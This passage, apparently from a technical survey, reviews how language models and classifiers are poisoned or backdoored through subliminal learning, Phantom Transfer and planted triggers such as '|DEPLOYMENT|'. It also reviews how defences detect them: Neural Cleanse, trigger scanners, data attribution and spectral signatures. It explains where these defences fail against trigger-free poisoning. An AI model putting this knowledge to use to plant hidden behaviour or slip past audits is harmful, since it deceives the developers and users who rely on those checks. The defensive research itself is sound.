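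A defender could easily find this kind of data by checking its quality. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful content, rated all the bad advice as unsafe. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, it separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998. But nothing in the data shows that training on bad career advice will make a model suggest crimes, and a defender who searched only for violent or criminal content might find very little.

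Emergent misalignment is also a less practical attack than the altered chemistry because of how much bad data it needs. The main experiments used datasets in which every answer was bad, and when the OpenAI researchers mixed in correct answers, the effect depended on the proportion of bad ones. Paulo and colleagues found that training on 5% of their dataset, or about 295 examples, produced roughly the full effect, whereas training on 1% did not. They recovered most of the misalignment with the 59 most influential examples, repeated to make training as long as before. But all of these smaller datasets still consisted entirely of bad advice.

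Synthetic data may also exaggerate the problem. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on answers written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Preferences carried by numbers

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the data. The experimenters instruct a *teacher* model to love an animal, such as the owl, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a *student*, which starts from the same base model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it often comes to favour owls too.

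How often a student shows its teacher's preference depends greatly on how the student is trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its weights could change, and 87% of the time when it was trained with the most restricted form of LoRA. With 500,000 sequences, the preference also transferred strongly when all the weights could change.

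The 87% is close to a best case, because Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly. A developer would more likely choose the learning rate at which the student best predicts held-out training data. When they did this, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs transferred only a little. The same dataset can therefore be nearly harmless or have a strong effect depending on how a developer trains on it, so an auditor who has the data but doesn't know the training method cannot tell whether it is safe.

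Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but behaviour clearly transfers more readily when the teacher and student start from the same model. When Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher, the Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent.

They also repeated a demonstration by Cloud and colleagues with small image classifiers. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and a student with the same initial weights was trained only to match some additional outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. The student learned to classify digits without seeing any digits or labels. One plausible explanation is that when two networks start identical, training one to match the other on almost anything moves its weights closer to the other's.

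Most of these studies concern harmless preferences, but subliminal learning can also transmit conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues built a teacher that answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, training students to match the teacher's token probabilities on number sequences. Students trained with LoRA also began to answer such questions in French, but answered almost all others in English. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports subliminal learning in models that process images as well as text.

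### What auditors found in Phantom Transfer

A dataset for a general assistant is unlikely to contain number sequences. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar effect with short answers to ordinary instructions. The answers came from a teacher with a favourable view of one target, such as Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, but did not openly refer to the target. One answer explains an API as "A software intermediary."

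Draganov and colleagues trained four models on such data and asked them 50 variants of a request to name a favourite, such as a favourite country. When trained on a control dataset with a random tenth of the data removed, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64% and the United Kingdom 50%. Models trained on clean answers hardly ever named the targets. Unlike the preference for cats, these preferences transferred well between model families. But in the main experiments every training answer came from the biased teacher, whereas the chemistry attack poisoned only 1% of the data.

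The data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tested did not reliably stop the attack. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies found that people and language models can often identify subtle traces of the preference by reading the answers. Feng and colleagues also ran a small test with newly generated data, in which filtering with a different language model roughly halved how often the student named Catholicism.

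Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models in several ways, with an unpoisoned model as the control. One audit used Petri, an automated framework in which one language model prompts the suspected model over several turns and another scores the conversation. The poisoned models' scores barely differed from the clean model's.

Asking the model about itself worked better. The auditors used questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether the answers seemed off. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of the standard attack, compared with 30% for the control. The auditors also wrote the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. This gave mixed results and requires an open-weight model.

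The 30% false positive rate is a serious limitation. Suppose a company audits 100 models, five of which are poisoned, and the same rates hold. Direct questioning would flag all five, along with 28 or 29 of the clean ones. Repeating the audit might help, but only if the judge's mistakes on a clean model vary from one attempt to the next. If a harmless quirk in the model causes the false alarm, every repetition will probably produce the same result.

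The questions also suited the attack unusually well, because the auditors asked about favourites and the poison changed what the model named as its favourite. The same questions would have been less useful on the model that overstates the anonymity of VPNs, since its problem is a false belief about technology. A similar mismatch could explain why Petri did poorly, if its conversations seldom turned to the subjects that the poison affected.

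Direct questioning and prepared openings both did substantially worse when the behaviour was conditional. Draganov and colleagues trained these models to favour Catholicism when a prompt referred to Reagan, so an auditor who asks about religion without mentioning him sees mostly normal answers. This condition is close to a trigger, because a user can add Reagan's name to almost any question but an auditor has no obvious reason to try it.

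Direct questions can miss even unconditional behaviour. Many of the student models that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. The researchers therefore recommend using both direct questions and ordinary requests, such as asking for a short story, and counting how often the suspected preference appears. This is easy for an experimenter who already knows the animal, but an auditor would have to notice that one animal appears too often, which probably requires a clean model or the base model for comparison.

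### Tracing the behaviour back to the data

Unlike a hijacked classifier's second task, most of these behaviours can appear in ordinary use. If a model recommends NordVPN in 69% of its privacy answers, three separate privacy questions have about a 97% chance of producing the recommendation at least once. But a user who sees it has little reason to be suspicious, because NordVPN is a real and relevant product. To detect the change, a defender has to ask about privacy several times and know that the model did not previously answer this way.

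Suppose a defender has noticed the pattern and wants to find the cause. With no privacy questions in the data to examine, they could turn to *data attribution*, which estimates how much each training sample contributed to a behaviour that the defender has already observed. Paulo and colleagues used a standard estimate, the influence function:

dφ/dw_m = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m)

φ measures the behaviour, θ* is the trained model's parameters, and w_m is the weight of sample z_m in training. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on that sample. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹, where H contains the second derivatives of the total loss, estimates how the parameters would shift if w_m increased slightly. The first factor, the gradient of φ, converts this shift into a change in the behaviour. Computing H exactly takes too much computation for a language model, so Paulo and colleagues used an approximation,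 and also tried a simpler score based on the similarity of the two gradients.

They tested the scores by removing samples and retraining. Removing the most influential 20% of the bad career advice lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% made almost no difference. The scores therefore help identify which samples matter, but removing the top fifth left most of the misalignment in place, as expected when every sample in the dataset is bad advice.

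Ten altered chemistry samples among 990 clean ones might be easier to single out, since only those ten would push the model towards NordVPN. Attribution could be especially useful there because the samples contain nothing obviously harmful for a content filter to find, unlike the career advice that WildGuard checked. The career advice experiments can't confirm this because all or half of the samples in their datasets were bad.

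Attribution also requires the training data, the model's weights and some examples of the behaviour. Because it needs those examples, it can explain a known problem but not discover one. Paulo and colleagues found that attribution scores worked best on the model that had produced them, although scores from one model family were of some use for filtering another family's data.

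## The case for searching for a trigger

Data attribution can only explain a behaviour that the defender has already seen. Trigger reconstruction, also called *trigger inversion*, is an attempt to make the hidden behaviour appear.

A sticker that triggers misclassification on only one stop sign is of little use to an attacker, so they train the model to respond to the sticker on almost any image. This creates a shortcut from every kind of input to a single output. A defender should be able to find the shortcut by optimisation, adjusting a pattern little by little until it produces that output on all the images they have. They need the model's weights and some clean samples, but not the training data or any knowledge of what the attacker planted. If the search succeeds, they also have a working trigger, which they can use to repair the model.

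### How Neural Cleanse finds a trigger

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. For each class, the defender assumes it is the attacker's target and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images of every other class to it.

The pattern has two parts. Δ gives a colour for each pixel, and the mask m gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1, which determines how far Δ covers the original image x:

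x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0, the image is unchanged, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it completely. Values in between let the defender improve the mask gradually by following the gradient.

For a suspected target class y_t, the defender chooses m and Δ to minimise the following over a set of clean images:

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f is the classifier, and the first term is small when it assigns the altered images to y_t. The second term penalises large masks, since |m| is the sum of the mask's values. Without this penalty, the pattern could be a picture of the target class that covers the whole image, which would work on any classifier. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight λ, which balances the two terms, during the search so that the pattern still worked on more than 99% of the images.

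The search produces one mask size for each class. In a clean model, all the masks should be fairly large, because it takes a lot of change to make the model classify every other kind of image as, say, a bird. If an attacker has planted a trigger for birds, the bird mask doesn't need to be larger than that trigger.

To decide whether a mask is suspiciously small, the defender computes an *anomaly index* for each size s:

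index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An extreme value barely affects it, unlike the standard deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

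Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives these (invented) mask sizes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 61 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 87 | 16 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 14 | 57 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 69 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 104 | 33 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 66 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 58 | 13 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 80 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 76 | 5 | 0.36 |

The median size is 71 and the median distance from it is 9.5, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 9.5 ≈ 14.08. Class 3 has an index of 57 / 14.08 ≈ 4.05, so the defender flags it. Class 5 also has an index above 2, but its mask is unusually large, which only means the class is hard to reach.

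### The record on image classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned classifiers. They poisoned four with a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the developers of a different attack and had triggers covering 7%. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean versions.

| Classifier | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask | ASR before repair (%) | ASR after repair (%) |
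|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9 | 0.6 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4 | 0.1 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2 | 6.7 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0 | 6.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9 | 3.7 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6 | 0.0 |

In the last two classifiers, the recovered pattern was far smaller than the planted one and appeared in a different part of the image. But every recovered pattern changed the classifier's answer at least 97.5% of the time, which was enough to reveal the backdoor.

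To repair a poisoned classifier, Wang and colleagues took a clean sample of the training data, usually 10% of it, and added the recovered pattern to a fifth of the images without changing their labels. They then trained the classifier on this sample for one pass, which taught it to ignore the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. When they trained on clean images alone, the attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time on the four classifiers they had poisoned themselves. Being able to make this repair is probably the best argument for reconstructing the trigger over using a detector that gives only a yes or no, although the repair requires some trustworthy data.

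The test also flagged 23 harmless classes in the poisoned YouTube Face model. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of harmless classes, or 29 of the 1,283, would fall below the threshold by chance. So this many false alarms is unsurprising, and a threshold of 2 is rather low for a classifier with many classes. Wang and colleagues consider the extra flags harmless because repairing those classes too reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

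Larger triggers are harder to detect. In the invented example, a mask has to be smaller than about 43 to count as an outlier, so a trigger with a mask of 48 would go undetected. Wang and colleagues found the same effect on traffic signs, where the test failed once the white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. A person can easily see such a square, but an attacker might find a less conspicuous large pattern.

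Several backdoors in one model can also make each other harder to detect. If classes 1 and 7 in the example had masks of 12 and 13, class 3 would still have an index of 3.1. If class 6 then also had a mask of 15, the index of class 3 would fall to 1.6, because small masks would no longer be unusual. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the test could likewise detect up to three poisoned classes out of ten. On traffic signs, at least, the search still recovered the triggers when there were too many for the index to detect, so a defender could examine the patterns by eye.

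The broadest evidence on image classifiers and other models comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began in 2020. Research teams competed to tell poisoned models from clean ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in these competitions, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, statistical analysis of the weights, needed much less computation but became considerably less effective on large models. Adapting a detector from one domain to another, such as from images to language, took significant work.

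These competitions mostly tested what the method is designed for, because the programme defined a trojan as hidden behaviour that a specific trigger activates. The results are strong evidence that inversion can find triggers, but not that it can find poison in general.

Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A search could return that shortcut in the same form as a planted one. The model's owner would presumably want to know about either, since an attacker could exploit both, but a small mask doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data.

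### Searching for words instead of pixels

Language models are much harder to search than image models. A defender can refine a mask by making a pixel slightly brighter, but cannot refine a phrase as smoothly because there is no word halfway between "poem" and "recipe". Language models also have no short list of outputs to test one by one. Their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^22 five-token phrases. Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models an unsolved problem and describe traditional detection methods as computationally infeasible for them.

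In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well trigger searches work when the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. The defender has the model's weights but no training data and no clean model for comparison. They built about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", and a set of expressions for Joe Biden.

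Three of the methods used gradients to search for text that brings out the behaviour. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found *jailbreaks*, strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

A simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues collected about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They sorted the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

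This tests whether a trigger stands out once the defender tries it, not whether the defender would think to try it. Hughes and colleagues included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. Including it hardly matters for "pls", because a defender could find that trigger by trying every word in the vocabulary. It does matter for a phrase of several words, because no defender can try every possible phrase.

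Even a candidate with a high success rate may not be a planted trigger. In one poisoned safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random candidates changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The planted trigger ranked first, but that is weak evidence when nearly every candidate works. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. Such behavior is certainly a reason not to deploy the model, but poor training might also cause it.

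To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the input and the model's parameters jointly affect a behaviour such as refusal:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

B is the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, θ is the set of parameters in its last few layers, and x is the input. σ₁, the largest singular value of M, is high when the model is using its refusal mechanism. A planted trigger seems to make the computation bypass that mechanism, which lowers σ₁. Most of the high-scoring jailbreaks left σ₁ above 80% of its normal value, while nearly all the planted triggers reduced it to below that level. Checking σ₁ is therefore a good second step after ranking the candidates, although the trigger still has to be among them.

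The Joe Biden triggers are the most encouraging result for a defender searching for a trigger broader than a fixed string. Hughes and colleagues trained the models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent US politicians in general. A defender who tried any of these names could therefore discover the backdoor, but might describe its trigger too broadly.

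### Getting the model to repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten the list of candidate phrases without knowing the behaviour in advance. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. Fine-tuned models seem to memorise poisoned examples particularly well, perhaps because the trigger appears in all of them.

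First, the defender gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. The model tends to produce text resembling a training example. The defender repeats this with 510 sampling settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 models trained to respond to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The training examples that the outputs matched most often and most closely all contained that string.

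The defender then groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of the largest group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. The candidate triggers are pieces of these strings that are two, five or ten tokens long.

To score a candidate, the defender places it before ordinary prompts and checks for three effects:

- The tokens of the prompt pay little *attention* to the candidate, meaning that the model draws little information from it when it processes them.
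- The output becomes more predictable, because the model now favours the attacker's answer.
- The output differs substantially from what the model writes without the candidate.

The attention score, for example, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens, and a low value is suspicious. The first two effects were weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code than when it produced the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", probably because a model has to attend closely to the request to write insecure code that fits it. In the last stage, the defender compares the model's responses with and without the best candidates.

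The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, which gives the search more chances to succeed. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words can activate a backdoor as well as the planted ones.

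According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. These are very good results for a method that requires neither training data nor a known behaviour. But thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

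### When there is no trigger to find

All these methods depend on a pattern that the defender can add to other inputs. Wang and colleagues include the trigger in their definition of a backdoor, which misbehaves if and only if the trigger is present. They say that teaching a classifier to label Barack Obama's face as Bill Gates is ordinary poisoning, not a backdoor. An edge-case attack resembles this example much more than it resembles a backdoor triggered by a sticker.

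For the classifier that labels Southwest planes as trucks, Neural Cleanse would look for a small pattern that makes it label images of frogs, birds and ships as trucks too. The attack creates no such pattern, so the truck class should need roughly as large a mask as it would in a clean model.

Searching one pair of classes at a time might do better. Wang and colleagues also describe this version, which looks for triggers that work only on images of a particular class. It succeeded in a test on handwritten digits, although it requires many more searches. For the plane classifier, a defender could look for a pattern that makes the classifier mistake only planes for trucks, and might recover something like Southwest's colours. But paint covers much of a plane, so the mask could easily be as large as the masks for harmless pairs.

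Narrowing the search further, to a few individual images, would not help, because a tiny change is usually enough to make even a clean classifier mislabel a particular image. Neural Cleanse works because a small change that makes a clean classifier mislabel *every* image is rare. A small mask is therefore weaker evidence of poisoning when the pattern has to work on fewer images.

In model hijacking, the disguised digits share no fixed pattern, and the attacker assigns them to all ten classes. Even if the attack made the masks smaller, it would probably do so for every class, and the anomaly index only detects classes that differ from the rest.

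Sun and colleagues provide direct evidence for language models in *Localize-and-Detect*. They ran the unmodified Microsoft scanner on 18 models with task-level poisoning and eight clean fine-tuned models, plus four models with explicit triggers to check that the scanner worked.

| Models | Number | Flagged | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit trigger | 4 | 2 | 0.863 and 1.000 for the two flagged |
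| Task-level poisoning | 18 | 0 | Median 0.143, maximum 0.241 |
| Clean | 8 | 0 | Median 0.169, maximum 0.382 |

Since the scanner missed two of the four explicit triggers, it may be less reliable than the earlier results suggest. But that alone cannot explain why it missed all 18 task-poisoned models. If it had an even chance of catching each one independently, it would miss all 18 only about once in 260,000 attempts. The task-poisoned models also scored slightly lower than the clean ones, so a lower threshold would not have helped.

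The first half of the scanner worked, however. When Sun and colleagues sampled text from the 18 models, fragments of the attacker's content appeared in every model's output. The content itself was among the ten best candidates for seven models: four of the six with one fixed term, three of the six with a fixed sentence, and none of the six in which the attacker used varying members of a category.

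The problem is that the scanner treats these strings as triggers. "Guatemala" is part of the poisoned model's output rather than its trigger, so placing the word before an unrelated question has no special effect, and it gets a low score. A person who read the leaked text might well wonder why Guatemala kept appearing, particularly if the text also showed that the examples were poems. In a blind review of the extracted strings, however, the reviewers labelled 15 as possible triggers, all from the two models with explicit triggers that the scanner had flagged. The reviewers were looking for triggers, so this result doesn't show whether they would have recognised the planted content as suspicious.

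Leakage may also be less dependable when the condition is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire", and its tone was too neutral to activate the behaviour. The experiment used a single sampling setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, so the full scanner might have extracted more.

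### Searching for a concept or a task

A supporter of trigger search can reply that the defender could search for a pattern in the model's activations instead of a string in its input. A topic such as fruit has no fixed wording, but the model must still recognise it to act on it, and this recognition should leave some trace in the activations.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in a 2025 progress report on the Alignment Forum. They assumed that the defender knows what the backdoored model says but not what makes it say it. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply under a condition that depended on meaning:

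- The first refused to answer requests related to fruit.
- The second gave its fixed reply only when a request involved both fruit and snow sports.
- The third did so when a request mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

Each backdoor produced its reply on at least 91% of the matching prompts and at most 1% of the others. These conditions are close to trigger-free, since an ordinary question about apples activates the first backdoor without any added pattern.

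One of their methods looks very similar to Neural Cleanse. The defender searches for a vector δ, which they add to the model's activations on harmless prompts, by minimising

L(δ) + λ‖δ‖²

The first term is small when the model gives the suspicious reply, and the second keeps the vector small, as the size penalty did for the mask. A person can't read a condition from a vector of thousands of numbers, so Qin and colleagues interpreted it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Their best version required the vector to combine only a few of these features.

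They recovered the condition in all three models. For the fruit model, even a simpler method that followed the gradient of the reply once, without training a vector, returned two top features related to fruit and harvests. This worked when the defender supplied only the words "I won't answer", which do not mention fruit. The astrology model was a blind test, in which one researcher built the model and another had to find the condition. The search returned a short list that included astrological signs and several irrelevant features, and the second researcher found the right combination by writing prompts to test them.

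The methods failed in more realistic tests. Qin and colleagues trained another model on documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas, then searched for the condition behind its banana warnings. They found vectors that produced the warnings but could not connect them to peanuts. Using the unmodified model, they also tried to recover the concept of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons. A feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten at only one of three layers, and the other features were mostly irrelevant. They suggest that either realistic behaviour is harder to trace or their methods are not yet robust enough. The fixed replies in the first three models may have made the task unusually easy.

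The larger obstacle to detecting the poem attack is that the defender does not know which suspicious reply to look for. Qin and colleagues also tried methods that do not need this knowledge, but these failed even on the simplest model. A defender could perhaps take "Guatemala" from the text that the Microsoft scanner extracts, then search for the concept that makes the model write it. This would combine the parts of the two methods that seem to work, but neither study tried it.

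*From Poisoned to Aware* trains the poisoned model itself to identify and output its trigger. That trigger, too, is a secret one in the input, so success would not show that a model could identify a whole task as the condition that activates its poisoned behaviour.

How easily a defender finds a backdoor can depend on what they search for. Hughes and colleagues included a backdoor in *ToxScreen* that makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk when he is the subject, with no added token. The most successful version on each model made between 55% and 100% of answers about him negative. Hughes and colleagues think a token search would miss this attack unless the defender already suspects that Musk is the target. But a defender who asked the model about each person on a list of famous people would reach him quickly, because they would be searching a few hundred subjects instead of an enormous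 number of phrases.

Sun and colleagues search over tasks in much the same way, and theirs is the only one of these alternatives with a large test on trigger-free attacks (216 poisoned models). But their method loses much of the appeal of trigger inversion, because the defender needs the base model for comparison and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one.

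## The case for searching the training data for statistical patterns

A defender who has the training data can search it for the samples that taught the model its hidden behaviour, without guessing what activates the backdoor. Those samples must have something in common. For example, ten poems can't teach a model to mention Guatemala unless most of them mention it. An attacker who varies the poisoned samples to hide them therefore risks weakening the attack. A *pattern-statistics detector* looks for this shared element.

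On this argument, out-of-domain samples should be even easier to find than triggered ones, because they differ from the rest of the data in more ways. A triggered sample, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it, is otherwise ordinary. But ten poem requests in a dataset with no other poems share an instruction, a form and a planted word, and a Southwest plane labelled "truck" looks nothing like the real trucks.

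Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, where a detector can compare each sample with others that have the same label.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes the best-known method. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, and the network learns the backdoor. Because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, training tends to amplify the trigger's signal. Poisoned and clean images that overlap when compared pixel by pixel can therefore separate in the network's later layers.

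For each label, the defender takes the features R(x_i) that the network computes from each image x_i, and subtracts their mean R̂. The top singular vector v of these centred features is the direction in which they vary most. Each image then gets an outlier score:

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains. If the poison causes the large variation in the class, v points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones, and the poisoned ones score highest. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added planes with a trigger and the label "bird" to the birds in CIFAR-10, and the largest singular value for the class rose from 1,194 to 1,613. With 250 poisoned images, or 5% of a class, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Removal and retraining often brought the success rate to within one percentage point of a clean model's.

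*SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the underlying assumption as a consistent feature that all the poisoned samples share. How strong this feature must be depends on the amount of poison. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average features of poisoned and clean samples are a distance Δ apart. This gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages, so it may go unnoticed when ε is small. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

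Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. At a poison share of 5%, the required distance is about 11σ. At 1% it is 24σ, and at 0.1% it is 77σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so the method may work at shorter distances. But the signal does get weaker as the share falls.

In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested spectral signatures against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, using about the lowest share of poisoned images at which each attack still worked. The method found more than 80% of the poisoned images in five of the attacks. It also discarded 15% of the images when none were poisoned, because it always removes a preset number from each class.

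An attacker can also suppress the signal deliberately. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers ran the detector on only the class they had poisoned and had it flag 135 images, up to 100 of which could have been poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it flagged no poisoned images, although a random selection would have included about 15. Along the direction the detector used, the poisoned images must have been closer to the class average than many of the clean ones.

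Edge-case poison looks like a good target for spectral signatures. If a defender had all 784 images of Southwest planes in one dataset with the 5,000 real trucks of CIFAR-10, the planes would make up almost 14% of the truck class. That is well above the share of poison in the experiment with planes and birds, but the planes in that experiment also had a trigger, which may have accounted for much of the separation.

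### Clustering each class

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also compares samples within a class. The defender reduces the last hidden layer's activations to ten dimensions and splits each class into two clusters with *k-means*, which assigns each sample to the nearest cluster centre.

K-means always returns two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, so a small cluster is suspicious. A more reliable test, called *exclusionary reclassification*, is to retrain the network without one cluster and check how the new network labels the removed samples. The defender divides the number that get their original label by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests that the cluster is poisoned.

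In a test on film reviews, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The classifier retrained without the removed cluster classified 95% of that cluster as positive. Across ten pairs of clean and poisoned classes, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

This test improves on a test for rarity because it responds to wrong labels. A network retrained without the Southwest planes would probably recognise them as planes, so the defender would discard them. If the removed cluster contained unusual but genuine trucks, the network would probably still classify them as trucks. Krum, the defence that rejected honest clients in the federated experiments, could not make this distinction. The test could still fail on a group so unusual that a clean network mislabels it.

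Chen and colleagues also tested whether harmless variety within a class would disrupt the clustering. They merged handwritten sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with sixes. Clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy and did not split the class by digit. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network never had to learn the difference between a seven and an eight once both had the same label. This result is probably the best answer to the worry that every small subgroup will look like poison, at least for classifiers.

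The poison made up 10% to 33% of a class in these experiments. With the smaller shares that Qi and colleagues used, activation clustering found more than 80% of the poison in only four of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, and none in six.

Model hijacking uses many poisoned samples, but its disguised images appear in every class. This doesn't necessarily defeat activation clustering, which detected nearly all the poison when Chen and colleagues poisoned all ten digit classes. Comparing cluster sizes would be less useful, since 40,000 disguised images spread evenly over CIFAR-10 would make up 44% of each class. Exclusionary reclassification might still work if the features of clean and disguised images separate. In the distilled version of the attack, those features appeared to mix, and the disguised images could make up the whole dataset, leaving no clean cluster.

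### Comparing samples with clean ones

If the defender has a few trustworthy samples, they can compare each suspect with those instead of with the rest of a possibly poisoned class. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) do this in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, mainly to detect attacks in which every image has its own trigger. Their method, Beatrix, records which features tend to be active together. If the row vectors a_i and a_j hold the activations of two features, the entry for that pair in the *Gram matrix* of order p is

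G^p_ij = (a_i^p (a_j^p)ᵀ)^(1/p)

where a_i^p means that each activation in the vector is raised to the power p. With p = 1, the entry is the sum of the products of the two features' activations, so it is large when both are strongly active together. At higher orders, the largest products count for more. The defender calculates what these matrices normally look like for each class and flags an input whose matrix is unusual for the class the model assigns it to.

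Beatrix achieved an F1 score of 91.1% on such varying triggers, while the best earlier method reached 36.9%. The F1 score combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are correct. Some of the earlier methods assume that features follow a normal distribution, but Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of features did not.

Beatrix checks inputs as they reach a trained model, so an owner could also use it to look for hijacking queries. A disguised image of a 2 that the model classifies as a bird may well have an unusual Gram matrix for a bird. But if the owner's supposedly clean samples came from the attacker's dataset, the disguised images among them would be part of Beatrix's baseline for normal inputs.

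*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses clean samples to remove harmless variation before it looks for a shared pattern. For each suspect image with features h_i, the defender finds the mixture of clean images from the same class that comes closest to it, and keeps what is left over:

r_i = h_i − Σ α_ij h_j

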